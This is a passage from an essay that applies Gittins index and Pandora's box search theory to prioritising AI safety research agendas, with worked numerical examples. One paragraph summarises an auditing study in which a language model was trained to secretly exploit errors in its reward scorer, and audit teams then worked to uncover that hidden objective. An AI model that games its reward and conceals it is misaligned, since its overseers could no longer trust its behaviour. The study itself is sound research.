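| 3 | 30 | 2 (probability 0.6) | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 (probability 0.8) | 13.24 |

State 1 gives a smaller immediate reward than state 2 but has the higher index, because it usually leads to state 3. The best plan from state 1 is to work for one period, work for a second only if the arm reaches state 3, and then leave. Its rate of return is (16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30)/(1 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 34/1.6 = 21.25.

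If these states were phases of a research agenda, state 4 might be a quarter spent building tools. A team with a guaranteed alternative that yields 12 should continue through this phase, even though the agenda yields only 4 during it. If the alternative yielded 15, the team should switch to it.

### An agenda with a track record

A quarter's results usually change the estimate of an agenda's chances but leave it uncertain. The simplest model of this is the Bernoulli bandit, which the earlier drug comparison used. Each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) describes the model for clinical trials, where each arm is a treatment and each pull is a patient.

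The prior is a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates with two parameters, a and b. They act as counts of successes and failures, with the prior supplying the starting counts. The uniform prior used earlier has a = b = 1. The pair (a, b) is the agenda's whole state, and a quarter of work changes it as follows:

- with probability a/(a + b) the quarter succeeds, and the state becomes (a + 1, b);
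- with probability b/(a + b) it fails, and the state becomes (a, b + 1).

The expected reward from the quarter is a/(a + b), which is the earlier formula for the expected success rate in different notation.

For an untried agenda in state (1, 1), with γ = 0.9, one can work out the ratio for several stopping rules by hand:

| When the team stops | Expected discounted reward | Expected discounted time | Ratio |
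|---|---|---|---|
| After one quarter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| After one quarter if it fails, otherwise never | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0.64 |
| At the first failure | 1.73 | 2.56 | 0.68 |

The best possible rule reaches 0.703, which is the agenda's Gittins index. This rule is slightly less strict than stopping at the first failure. It stops if the first or second quarter fails, but continues if the first failure comes after two successes.

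How far the index exceeds the mean depends on how much the team still has to learn. The values below come from *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985), which lists lump sums. Multiplying these by 0.1 gives the index per quarter at γ = 0.9. All six agendas have an expected success rate of 0.5.

| Record, starting from a uniform prior | State | Lump sum | Index per quarter |
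|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | (1, 1) | 7.028 | 0.703 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | (2, 2) | 6.346 | 0.635 |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | (5, 5) | 5.676 | 0.568 |
| 9 successes, 9 failures | (10, 10) | 5.373 | 0.537 |
| 49 successes, 49 failures | (50, 50) | 5.082 | 0.508 |
| 99 successes, 99 failures | (100, 100) | 5.042 | 0.504 |

A first success would raise the untried agenda's expected rate from 0.5 to 0.67, and the team could then continue with it for as long as the higher rate lasted. After 99 successes and 99 failures, another success would raise the expected rate by only 0.0025. The team would have almost nothing left to learn about the agenda's rate, so the freedom to quit would add almost nothing to its index. Uncertainty also raises the index more when the team is more patient. Villar and colleagues give an index of 0.870 for an untried arm at γ = 0.99.

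### An untried agenda against a proven one

The same published values can rank an untried agenda above one with a good record. An established agenda with 19 successes and 9 failures has an expected success rate of 0.667 and an index of 0.690. The untried agenda has an expected success rate of only 0.5, but its index is 0.703, so the lead should give it the next quarter.

If that quarter succeeds, the new agenda's index rises to 0.800 and the team stays with it. If the quarter fails, the index drops to 0.500 and the team goes back to the established agenda. The team will probably stay there, because even ten further failures in a row would leave the established agenda's index at 0.520, still above the new one's.

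A single bad quarter can thus shelve an agenda for good, and the decision may be wrong. After one failure, there is still a one-in-nine chance that the new agenda's true success rate is above two-thirds. Chakravorty and Mahajan report more generally that the index policy eventually settles on one arm for ever, and that this arm has a positive probability of not being the best one. The policy is still optimal under discounting, because further checking gives up reward now and most of its benefit comes later, when it counts for less.

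This matters if the funder wants to learn which agenda is best, perhaps to advise others, as well as to get good results from its own money. The index serves only the second aim. In simulated trials, Villar and colleagues found that bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment but severely limited statistical power, so the trials often could not establish a difference between treatments. They propose randomly assigning a fixed share of patients to the standard treatment and letting the index choose among the experimental ones. A funder could similarly reserve some effort for a comparison that the index alone would cut short.

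How much a first failure lowers the index also depends on the model. Under a uniform prior, a failure is strong evidence of a low success rate, because very low rates were as likely as any others. The Bernoulli bandit also assumes the same success rate in every quarter, including the first, so it doesn't allow for slow starts. A model with distinct phases, like the four-state arm, would be more suitable for an agenda that needs a year of preparation.

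In the Bernoulli model, a success always raises an agenda's index, a failure always lowers it, and the indices of idle agendas don't change. An agenda that had the highest index before a successful quarter therefore still has the highest index afterward, so a success never gives the lead a reason to switch agendas.

### How to compute an index

Edwards argues that people have avoided the Gittins index largely because of its reputation for being hard to compute, and he supplies open-source code for two common models. His method, calibration, directly follows the definition of the index. He guesses a sure payment and works out whether a team offered that payment should start on the agenda. If it should, the guess was too low; otherwise, the guess was at least high enough. Each round halves the range of possible values, so fourteen rounds are enough to estimate an index between 0 and 1 to within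 0.0001.

In each round, one solves the team's stopping problem backwards from a distant date. One assumes that the team learns nothing more from that date on and sticks with the better option for ever. For each earlier quarter, one compares quitting with working for one more quarter. The assumption about the distant date has very little effect because of discounting. Edwards computed the index for 5,151 states in just over four minutes, looking 200 pulls ahead.

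Katehakis and Derman used another method, which replaces the sure lump sum with an option to return the agenda to its starting state at any time. When the lump sum equals the index, it is worth exactly as much as the agenda in its starting state, so replacing it with the restart option doesn't change the agenda's value. The lump-sum index is therefore the value of the agenda with the restart option, and the team can calculate it without guessing at lump sums.

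Either way, the same table of values works for any number of agendas that fit the model. Villar and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, new treatments can join a trial partway through. For agendas that don't fit a standard model, Baas and colleagues estimate the index from simulated futures, which requires only a program that generates plausible sequences of results.

Small errors in calculating the index do little harm. Edwards notes that an error can change the choice only when two indices are close, and then the wrong arm is nearly as good as the right one. Errors in the prior can do more harm, because they make the index wrong even when the calculation is accurate.

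Very patient decision-makers can approximate the index with a quantile. Russo (2019) showed that for arms with normally distributed rewards, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the current beliefs about the arm's mean as γ approaches 1. The index is then roughly the highest mean reward that is still plausible. At ordinary values of γ, this approximation can be far off, at least in the Bernoulli model. For an untried agenda with a uniform prior, the quantile is 0.90 and the index 0.70 at γ = 0.9, and the quantile is 0.99 and the index 0.87 at γ = 0.99.

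### A pilot before a full study

Scully and Terenin's two-stage box, a pilot followed by a full study, is a simple model of staged review, in which a funder decides after each stage whether to continue. The numbers here are invented. A pilot costs 1 and looks promising with probability 0.3. The full study costs 4 and succeeds with probability 0.5 after a promising pilot and 0.05 after an unpromising one. Success is worth 20, and after a failure the team falls back on the sure alternative. There is no discounting, so the index is a lump sum, G.

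One works backwards, as Scully and Terenin do. After a promising pilot, the team is indifferent between the full study and a sure G when

G = −4 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5G, so G = 12.

After an unpromising pilot, the study would cost 4 for an expected return of 1, and a team whose fallback is worth zero or more should stop. Before the pilot, the team has to pay 1, then faces a 0.3 chance of being in the promising case and a 0.7 chance of taking the fallback:

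G = −1 + 0.3 × (−4 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5G) + 0.7G, so 0.15G = 0.8 and G ≈ 5.3.

Now suppose that the team had to commit to the full study without a pilot. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, and

G = −4 + 0.185 × 20 + 0.815G, so G ≈ −1.6.

The project would never start. (If the team could settle for zero after a failure instead of taking a negative fallback, the index would be −0.3, the study's expected net gain. It is negative in both cases.)

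The formula from Weitzman's all-or-nothing projects, R − c/p, gives the same results if c is the expected total cost of a plan and p its overall chance of success. It also makes the plans easy to compare:

| Plan | Expected cost | Chance of success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full study without a pilot | 4 | 0.185 | −1.6 |
| Pilot, then full study only if promising | 2.2 | 0.15 | 5.3 |
| Pilot, then full study regardless | 5 | 0.185 | −7.0 |

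The pilot nearly halves the expected cost. It also slightly lowers the chance of success, because the team drops a few projects that would have worked but looked unpromising in the pilot. The benefit depends entirely on the team being willing to stop, because if it always runs the full study, the pilot only adds expense.

The rise from 5.3 to 12 can change the project's priority. If a rival agenda has an index of 9, the lead should start with the rival. But if another group has already run the pilot and published a promising result, the full study should go before the rival. The index counts only future costs and rewards, so who paid for the pilot and how much it cost don't matter. A project with a third or fourth tranche needs the same calculation with more steps, starting from the last tranche and working back.

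The decision to start depends heavily on how well a promising pilot predicts success. If the chance of success after a promising pilot is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the index before the pilot falls from 5.3 to 1.7. At 0.35 the index is below zero, so the team should not run the pilot. The full study would still have an index of 8.6 after a promising result, but the three-in-ten chance of getting that result is too low to justify the pilot.

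## Why the index rules are optimal and which assumptions the proof uses

Each agenda's Gittins index depends on that agenda alone, yet a team that always works on the agenda with the highest index does as well as any policy could across all its agendas. Weber lists more than twenty papers from 1979 to 2003 that give new proofs of this theorem or reformulate it. *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a proof that needs almost no algebra. Weber supposes that the team pays a fee for each period of work, then compares the rewards with the fees. The proof also shows what each assumption does.

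### A fee for every quarter of work

The fee in Weber's proof is the previous section's tax on each use of an arm. The fair fee is the highest fee at which starting on an agenda is still worthwhile, and it equals the agenda's Gittins index. A team that pays this fee, keeps whatever the agenda yields and may quit at any time can at best break even on average.

Kesselheim (2020), in *Gittins Index Theorem*, gives an example with no randomness. The discount factor γ is 1/2, and successive quarters of work pay 1, 10, 1, 1 and then nothing. If the fee is λ, a team that works for two quarters and quits makes

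(1 − λ) + ½(10 − λ) = 6 − 1.5λ,

which is zero when λ = 4. No other quitting date would justify a higher fee. A team that quit after one quarter could afford only 1, and a third quarter would bring in 1 for another fee of 4. The fair fee is therefore 4. At that price the team loses 3 in the first quarter and gains 6 in the second, which counts for half as much.

After two quarters the best work is over, and the fair fee for the next quarter is only 1. A team still paying 4 would quit. At this point Weber lowers the fee to the level at which continuing is again just worthwhile, and he does the same whenever the team would otherwise leave. He never raises it. After the first quarter of Kesselheim's example the index jumps to 10, because the next quarter pays 10, but the team still pays 4. The fee at any moment is thus the lowest index that the agenda has had so far:

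| Quarter of work | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Index | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fee | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The discounted rewards add up to 1 + 5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 6.375. The discounted fees add up to 4 + 2 + 0.25 + 0.125, which is the same.

### Why no policy can make a profit

The team can now choose among several agendas, each with its own fee. Work on each agenda divides into stretches during which the fee stays constant, such as the first two quarters in the example. Weber sets the fee so that a team that completes a stretch breaks even on average.

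The team might try to do better by leaving a stretch early, or by interrupting it to work on something else. But in the middle of a stretch the agenda's index is at least as high as the fee, so the rest of the stretch is worth zero or more. A team that abandons it gives up that value, and a team that postpones it receives the value later, when it counts for less. Results from other agendas don't help the team to time its work, since they contain no information about this one. For every policy, therefore,

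expected discounted reward ≤ expected discounted fees.

The two sides are equal for the index policy. As Kesselheim points out, a team that follows this policy leaves an agenda only when the agenda's index reaches a new low. A stretch also ends at that point, so the team never leaves a stretch unfinished.

### Why the highest fee should come first

No policy can earn more than it pays in fees, so a policy that pays the largest possible total and still breaks even must be optimal. The rest of the proof shows that the index policy pays the largest total.

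Kesselheim's notes and Singla's version in *Gittins' Index Theorem* (2022) handle the randomness by fixing every agenda's results in advance. It is as if each agenda had a sealed list of results, and each quarter of work on it revealed the next entry, no matter when that quarter came. Each agenda's fees then also form a fixed list, and they never rise from one entry to the next. A policy can change only the order in which the team works through the lists.

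In Weber's example, one arm has the fees 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. A player who always pays the higher of the two next fees pays

20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2.

After any number n of pulls, this player has paid the n largest fees on the two lists, so no other order of pulls can give a larger total by then. Discounting gives more weight to early payments, so no other order can give a larger discounted total either. This holds for every possible pair of lists, so it also holds on average. The player doesn't need to see the lists in advance, because they only need to compare the next fee on each.

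The agenda with the highest index also has the highest fee (apart from ties), so the index policy pays the fees in this order, which completes the proof.

Adding a steady agenda to Kesselheim's example shows how other policies fall short. This agenda is certain to pay 3 every quarter, so its fee is always 3. We can call the original agenda the two-quarter agenda, since nearly all its value comes in the first two quarters.

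| Plan | Discounted reward | Discounted fees |
|---|---|---|
| Two-quarter agenda for two quarters, then the steady one | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Steady agenda for one quarter, the two-quarter agenda for two, then the steady one | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| The two agendas in alternate quarters, starting with the two-quarter agenda, then the steady one from the fourth quarter | 5.75 | 7.25 |
| Steady agenda throughout | 6 | 6 |

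The first plan is the index policy. A team that begins with one steady quarter still breaks even, but it pays a fee of 3 before the two fees of 4. A team that alternates pays almost as much in fees as the index policy, but it interrupts the two-quarter agenda after the unprofitable first quarter. The gain of 6 arrives a quarter late and is worth 1.5 instead of 3, which accounts for the whole gap between the team's fees and its reward. A team that considers only the next quarter's reward would choose 3 over 1 every time and earn 6 in total.

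### Weitzman's rule as a special case

Weber turns each of Pandora's boxes into an arm. The first pull costs c and reveals the reward v. Each later pull pays (1 − γ)v, so a player who keeps pulling for ever receives an income worth v in total. An opened box then has a lump-sum index of v, and a closed box has the index z that solves

z = −c + γ·E[max(v, z)].

This is Weitzman's equation for a test that takes one period. The index policy opens boxes in descending order of z until an opened box has the highest index. An opened box's index never changes, so the player then draws income from that box forever, which is worth as much as stopping and taking the reward.

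This conversion needs discounting. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, treats Pandora's problem without discounting as a case of a golf problem from Dumitriu, Tetali and Winkler. A golfer has several balls on the course, pays for every stroke, and finishes as soon as one ball is in the hole. Each of Pandora's boxes corresponds to a ball that needs two strokes, one to open the box and one to take the reward. The ordinary bandit problem is also a golf problem, in which every stroke ends the game with the same probability, 1 − γ.

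When the argument is applied to boxes, Pandora pays a single fee when she takes a reward, equal to the smaller of v and z. She keeps any amount by which v exceeds z, which averages exactly c by the definition of the reservation price. She therefore breaks even at best on opening a box, and her expected reward net of opening costs cannot exceed the fee she expects to pay. Under Pandora's rule, she always takes the reward with the highest fee and never passes over a v that is above its own z.

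The earlier example with the 14 box and the 18 box confirms this. Their reservation prices are 12 and 13, and Pandora already holds 10. The highest fee is 13 if the 18 box holds its prize, 12 if only the 14 box does, and 10 if both are empty. Its average is

0.2 × 13 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.4,

which is the value of the best plan. A searcher who opens the 14 box first pays 12 instead of 13 in the one case in ten where both boxes hold prizes, so she expects 0.1 less.

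Scully and Terenin prove a general theorem for both models. It requires either discounting with bounded rewards, or arms that are certain to reach an end and have finite expected totals. They also prove the converse, that a policy is optimal only if it always takes an option with the highest index.

### Where each assumption enters

Scully and Terenin describe the theorem as "rather fragile" because modest changes to the problem can make the whole proof technique fail. Each assumption below supports a particular step of the proof.

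| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agendas stay frozen | The next entry on an agenda's list is the same however long the team waits | Fees depend on when the team does the work, so an index that ignores waiting can give the wrong order |
| Agendas are independent | Results elsewhere can't tell the team when an agenda is worth its fee | Work on one agenda can have extra value because of what it reveals about others |
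| The team works on one agenda at a time | The team merges all the lists into a single sequence | Parallel teams may leave a long agenda until last, when only one of them can work on it |
| Discounting is geometric | A stretch that breaks even now would also break even if it began in five years | The fair fee depends on the date |
| The probabilities are known | The lead can calculate the fair fee | Some fees are too high or too low, and the team works in the wrong order |
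| Each agenda can advance in only one way | Each agenda has a single list of fees | The best way to pursue one agenda can depend on what the others offer |
| Switching is free | The team can move between lists whenever the order of fees requires it | The index policy may switch more often than is worthwhile |
| The aim is expected value | Breaking even on average is enough, and averages add up across agendas | A lead who especially wants to avoid bad outcomes may reject work that is fair on average |

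The proof needs geometric discounting only to set the fees. Once the lists are fixed, paying the highest fee first would be best under any weights that fall over time. The fees depend on how much next quarter counts relative to this one, and only geometric discounting keeps that ratio the same at every date. If nothing counted after the current quarter, the fair fee in Kesselheim's example would be 1 instead of 4, because the payment of 10 would come too late to count.

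The assumption of "known probabilities" means that the lead knows the prior over an agenda's success rate and how likely each result would be at each possible rate. The lead doesn't need to know the true rate, because the fair fee already allows for whatever the team may learn about it.

The proof assumes that each agenda can advance in only one way, which rules out a common choice in research management. A lead who can either run a pilot or go straight to the full study has two possible lists for the same agenda, and the choice between them may depend on how good the fallback is. The same problem arises when a developer can adopt a method without testing it, which Scully and Terenin call optional inspection. Their general theorem doesn't cover this case.

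The case of several teams is partly solved. *On the optimality of the Gittins index rule for multi-armed bandits* gives a condition on the rewards under which it is optimal for several teams to take the agendas with the highest indices. Its examples show that when the condition doesn't hold, this policy is optimal in some cases but not in others.

The proof also assumes that the set of agendas is fixed. Scully and Terenin warn that the index policy may not be optimal if new options can appear in an arbitrary way. In the example with the steady agenda, suppose that a new agenda yielding 12 every quarter will become available next quarter. A team that follows the index policy spends this quarter on the two-quarter agenda and gets 1, expecting 10 next quarter, but then switches to the new agenda. Its total over the two quarters is 13, whereas a team that spent this quarter on the steady agenda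 would get 15. An AI safety funder who expects better proposals next year is in a similar position, and should be wary of starting work that is worthwhile only if it continues uninterrupted.

But the theorem doesn't need every condition in the simple model. El Karoui and Karatzas (1993), in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*, prove it for arms whose next step can depend on their entire history, so it can apply even when a research lead can't summarise an agenda in a simple current state. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem*, covers arms whose steps take varying amounts of time. Scully and Terenin show that, without discounting, the policy remains optimal for a searcher who keeps several rewards instead of one, provided that the rewards' values add up.

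If an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, but Scully and Terenin give cases in which the index policy still performs very well despite no longer being optimal. The size of the loss depends on the violation, so a research lead has to work it out separately for each one.

### What one more agenda adds

Weber's 1992 paper also uses the fee argument to prove a new result about the value of having more projects to choose from. Let V(S) be the expected total that a team can get from a set of agendas S under the best policy. Weber shows that V is submodular, meaning that an extra agenda adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. If T contains everything in S and perhaps more, and agenda i is in neither, then

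V(S with i) − V(S) ≥ V(T with i) − V(T).

V(S) is the average discounted total of the merged list, so it depends on how large the top n fees are for each n. A new agenda raises V(S) only when its fees displace smaller ones from the top n. The more agendas the team already has, the larger the fees a new one must displace, and the less it adds to V(S).

In the example, the two-quarter agenda is worth 6.375 on its own but adds only 1.5 to the total when the team already has the steady agenda. The difference is larger for Weitzman's two technologies, where omega is worth 19.7 on its own but adds less than 1 when the department already has alpha.

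Keeping an agenda available may cost money even while nobody works on it, for example because a specialist has to stay on the staff. An agenda never adds more to a portfolio than it would be worth alone, so if its value alone doesn't cover that cost, the funder can reject it without looking at the rest of the portfolio. If an agenda isn't worth its upkeep in a small portfolio, adding other agendas won't make it worth keeping.

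The result also helps with a question that Pandora's rule leaves open: which projects to choose when there is money for only a few. According to *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard for such functions in general, so no known method is always both exact and fast. A funder can instead build the set one agenda at a time, always adding the one that raises the total value most. This greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. For a department that can afford only one technology, it correctly picks alpha.

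These conclusions depend on the same assumptions as the index policy, and independence is probably the most doubtful of them. Two safety methods might add nothing alone but a great deal together, which is the reverse of submodularity, and a funder who judged them one at a time would reject both.

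## When agendas inform one another, combine or run in parallel

Both index rules score each agenda without regard to the others. But alignment agendas share premises, tools and staff, and a developer may use products from several agendas together. Some of these links require little or no correction to the index, but others reverse the recommended order.

### Two agendas that rest on one assumption

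Suppose agendas A and B both depend on the assumption that AI models find it hard to deceive people without practice. The lead gives this assumption a probability of 0.5. Investigating A costs 1 and produces a method worth 3 if the assumption is true. Investigating B costs 6 and produces a method worth 14 if it is true. If the assumption is false, neither agenda produces anything. The developer will adopt only one method, and results arrive without delay.

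The formula for all-or-nothing projects gives the reservation prices:

A: 3 − 1/0.5 = 1

B: 14 − 6/0.5 = 2

Pandora's rule therefore starts with B. If B succeeds, the search is over. If B fails, the assumption is false, so A can't succeed either and the lead stops. This plan is worth −6 + 0.5 × 14 = 1.

Now suppose the lead starts with A. If A fails, the lead has spent only 1 and knows not to pay for B. If A succeeds, B is certain to succeed as well, and it is better to pay 6 for a prize of 14 than to stop with 3. This plan is worth

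−1 + 0.5 × (14 − 6) = 3.

The lead never uses A's own prize, because the plan ends with either 14 or nothing. A acts as a pilot for B. It costs 1 and has an even chance of saving the 6 that B would cost.

The agendas don't have to succeed together for A to be a good pilot. If they rest on opposite assumptions, exactly one of which is true, a failure of A is good news about B:

| How the agendas are related | Value of starting with B | Value of starting with A |
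|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.25 | 1 |
| Same assumption | 1 | 3 |
| Opposite assumptions | 2 | 4.5 |

A fairly weak link can also be enough to make starting with A better. If B's chance of success is 50 per cent, A should come first when its success would raise that chance by more than about 14 percentage points and its failure would lower it by the same amount.

Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things equal, a searcher should favour a box whose contents are highly correlated with those of other boxes, because opening it also provides information about the others. But he saw no easy way to turn this into a simple rule.

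### What recomputing the index leaves out

An obvious fix is to update the odds and recompute the reservation prices after every result. In the example, this leads to the right second decision. If A succeeds, B's reservation price rises from 2 to 8, above the 3 in hand, so the lead goes on to investigate B. If A fails, B is no longer worth investigating.

The first decision is still wrong. Before any results, the reservation prices are 1 and 2, so the lead starts with B. Scully and Terenin describe a recomputed index as one that accounts for past correlations but disregards future ones. Recomputing updates B's index with what earlier trials have revealed, but A's index still omits the value of what trying A will reveal about B.

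This can lose almost all the value of the search. If B costs 6.9 instead of 6 and A's prize is 2 instead of 3, the reservation prices are 0 for A and 0.2 for B. A lead who recomputes the index starts with B and nets 0.1, while starting with A would net 2.55. As B's cost approaches 7, the ratio of the larger value to the smaller grows without limit.

An agenda may be worth pursuing first even if it yields no useful product. In the original example, starting with A would still be worth 3 if A's prize were zero but its result revealed whether the assumption was true. A's reservation price would then be negative, so someone following Pandora's rule would never pursue it.

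Work on "model organisms", AI models deliberately trained to have a flaw, is a real example of this kind. No developer would want to release such a model, but it can show whether other agendas' tools work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable parts. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

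The exercise produced evidence about several agendas at once. A lead who scored the flawed model only by its direct use to a developer would have missed most of its value. The evidence was partial, because a tool that finds a planted flaw may miss one that arises by itself. The successful teams also combined several kinds of evidence, so it is unclear from their success how much interpretability contributed. In terms of the example, A and B were linked, but the strength of the link was unknown.

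### Searching among correlated boxes

A lead can compare the plans directly when there are only two agendas, but with many, the best plan may be a large tree in which every result changes which agenda to open next. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) describes the difficulty as a conflict between finding a good box quickly and learning about the unopened ones. This conflict doesn't arise when the boxes are independent.

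*Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first approximation methods for correlated boxes. In its model, the searcher can draw samples from the joint distribution of the boxes' contents, much as a funder might study records of comparable past programmes. Even with these samples, no efficient method can come close to the best fully adaptive plan in general. For example, the contents of the first box might encode the location of the best box. A searcher who knew the code could go straight there, but learning the code might take an enormous number of samples.

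Researchers have therefore mostly compared their methods with a weaker standard, the best plan that fixes the order in advance and uses results only to decide when to stop. For independent boxes, this restriction does not lower the best expected payoff, because Pandora's rule is optimal and already has that form.

They have also mostly studied a version in which the searcher minimises a total cost. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, give the example of a company that wants to release a language model as early as possible. Each box is a combination of design choices. Opening it means running a small-scale test, which takes time and reveals how long full training would take with that combination. The company wants to minimise the total time spent on tests and training.

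For this version, Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, show that recomputing reservation prices after each box works reasonably well. They prove guarantees for two ways of updating:

- If the searcher updates only on the fact that the last result was not good enough to stop, the expected cost is at most 4.428 times that of the best fixed-order plan.
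- If the searcher updates on the exact result, the bound is 5.828.

The second method uses more information but has a weaker guarantee. The guarantees only limit how badly each method can do, and the second may well do better in a typical case. The first also has the advantage that a searcher can learn to apply it from a manageable number of samples. With independent boxes, both reduce to Weitzman's original rule.

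Bansal and colleagues lower the factor to 4, and no efficient method can guarantee less unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their method solves an optimisation problem to decide roughly how early to open each box, then uses the solution to draw a random order, instead of ranking boxes by an index. The searcher stops when a measure of time spent searching reaches half the cost of the best option found.

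These guarantees don't carry over to a lead who wants to maximise benefits minus costs, as in the example with A and B, because a small increase in costs can eliminate a small net gain. If the best plan spends 99 to obtain a prize worth 100, a plan that spends 100 for the same prize costs only about 1 per cent more but gains nothing. Beyhaghi and Cai report that, with correlated boxes and this aim, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best fixed-order plan's net gain.

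That describes the hardest cases. Much of the correlation between alignment agendas probably comes from a few shared assumptions, which is a simpler structure than an arbitrary joint distribution. A lead who can list those assumptions can look for a cheap test of each before funding the expensive agendas that depend on them.

### The index in Bayesian optimisation

Experiments in Bayesian optimisation provide evidence on how well a recomputed index performs. Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. One use is finding the training settings that give a machine-learning model the best performance. Each possible input is like a box, and evaluating the function at that input opens the box. Nearby inputs tend to give similar results, so the boxes are correlated.

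Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, a group that includes Scully and Terenin, applied Weitzman's formula directly. After each evaluation they update the probability distribution of the function f. They then give every input x the score g that solves

E[max(f(x) − g, 0)] = λc(x),

where c(x) is the cost of evaluating that input and λ controls how heavily costs count. The next evaluation goes to the input with the highest score. The rule would be optimal if the updated distribution had no correlations left in it.

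Xie and colleagues compared the index with standard methods, usually over 16 runs per problem. Their main rivals were versions of expected improvement, which is one-step lookahead, and methods that plan several steps ahead. The results depended on the problem:

| Problem | Result for the index |
|---|---|
| Random functions of 8 variables | About as good as one-step lookahead, and as good as or better than planning several steps ahead |
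| Random functions of 16 variables | Clearly better than planning several steps ahead |
| Random functions of 32 variables, equal costs | No better than choosing inputs at random, like every other method |
| Pest Control (25 variables) and Lunar Lander (12) | As good as or better than the rivals |
| Robot Pushing (14 variables) | Poor; one-step lookahead did best |
| Rosenbrock, a standard test function (16 variables) | Worse than one-step lookahead |

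Xie and colleagues expected the index to do best with many variables, at least until the problem is too hard for any method. With many variables, most inputs are far apart and reveal little about one another, which makes the problem more like Weitzman's. They suspect the index did badly on Robot Pushing and Rosenbrock because the functions had fewer separate peaks than the probability model implied. A variant that starts with a high λ and halves it whenever the rule would stop proved more robust.

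These experiments suggest that ignoring future learning is often harmless when each trial gives information about only a few close neighbours. This is less likely to hold for alignment agendas that share an assumption, because one result could change the prospects of many of them. The experiments also allowed many evaluations, so an early mistake used up only a small part of the budget, whereas a funder choosing among ten agendas may have no room for such a mistake.

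### Keeping more than one method

In Pandora's problem the searcher keeps only the best reward, but a developer may adopt several safety methods. The index policy is still optimal if there is no discounting and the total benefit is the sum of the methods' individual benefits.

If Pandora can keep more than one reward, the reservation prices stay the same, but the search lasts longer. In the earlier example, she holds 10, the 18 box has a reservation price of 13, and the 14 box has one of 12. If she can keep only one reward, she stops after finding the 18. If she can keep two, she goes on to open the 14 box, because its reservation price is higher than the 10 she would otherwise keep as her second reward.

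The same approach works for more complicated restrictions, provided that a greedy algorithm would be optimal if all the values were known. Such an algorithm repeatedly takes the most valuable item that still fits with those already chosen. Suppose a developer can use at most one training method and one monitoring method. If it knew every method's value, it could take the best of each kind. Otherwise, it can apply the greedy algorithm to indices instead of values, skipping any method whose kind has already been chosen.

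Greedy choice can fail when methods use different amounts of a limited resource. Suppose one method is worth 10 and needs all of a developer's engineers, while two others are worth 6 each and each need half of the engineers. A greedy developer takes the first method and gets 10, although the other two together would give 12. An index policy has the same weakness, but Scully and Terenin report that for some problems where greedy choice guarantees a certain fraction of the best total, the index policy guarantees the same fraction.

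Costs can combine as well as benefits. Two agendas might use the same specially trained models, so starting the first reduces the cost of the second. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a result for cases where adding agendas to a set never raises the cost of adding another: the best plan can still fix its order in advance. But finding a good order may be impractical, because even an approximate answer can require knowing the costs of exponentially many combinations.

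### Agendas that need each other

The index does much worse when agendas are complementary, meaning that each adds more value if the other succeeds. Suppose one team tries to build a detector for harmful actions by an AI system, and another looks for a way to stop those actions in time. Each project costs 1. The detector has a 0.8 chance of success and the stopping method a 0.5 chance. If both succeed, they are worth 10 together, but either alone is worth nothing. A lead who scores the projects separately rejects both.

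The two projects should be treated as two stages of a single project. The lead should start with the stopping method and build the detector only if it succeeds. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the chance of completing both is 0.4. This gives an expected net gain of 0.4 × 10 − 1.5 = 2.5 and a reservation price for the pair of 10 − 1.5/0.4 = 6.25. Starting with the detector would raise the expected cost to 1.8.

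When every project must succeed, the lead should start with the one that has the highest probability of failure per unit of cost, because its failure makes the others pointless. This reverses the order for projects that aim at the same prize, where the lead starts with the one that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost.

Bundling works if each part belongs to only one bundle. If the detector could work with any of three stopping methods, the three bundles would overlap, and progress on the detector would change the value of all of them. The bundles would no longer be independent arms, so the lead would have to compare whole plans.

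A one-way dependence is easier to handle. Suppose a tool costs 2 to build and is useful only for a second agenda, which costs 1 and has an even chance of yielding 20. Before the tool exists, the two steps together have a reservation price of 20 − 3/0.5 = 14, and the tool should receive that score. Beyhaghi and Cai report that an index of this type is optimal if each box has at most one predecessor, so that the dependencies branch like a tree. If some boxes can be opened after any one of several predecessors, it is NP-hard even to find a plan that achieves a fixed fraction of the best value.

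(Agendas can also create opportunities that nobody had listed at the start, which is a different problem because the set of arms then changes.)

### Benefits collected along the way

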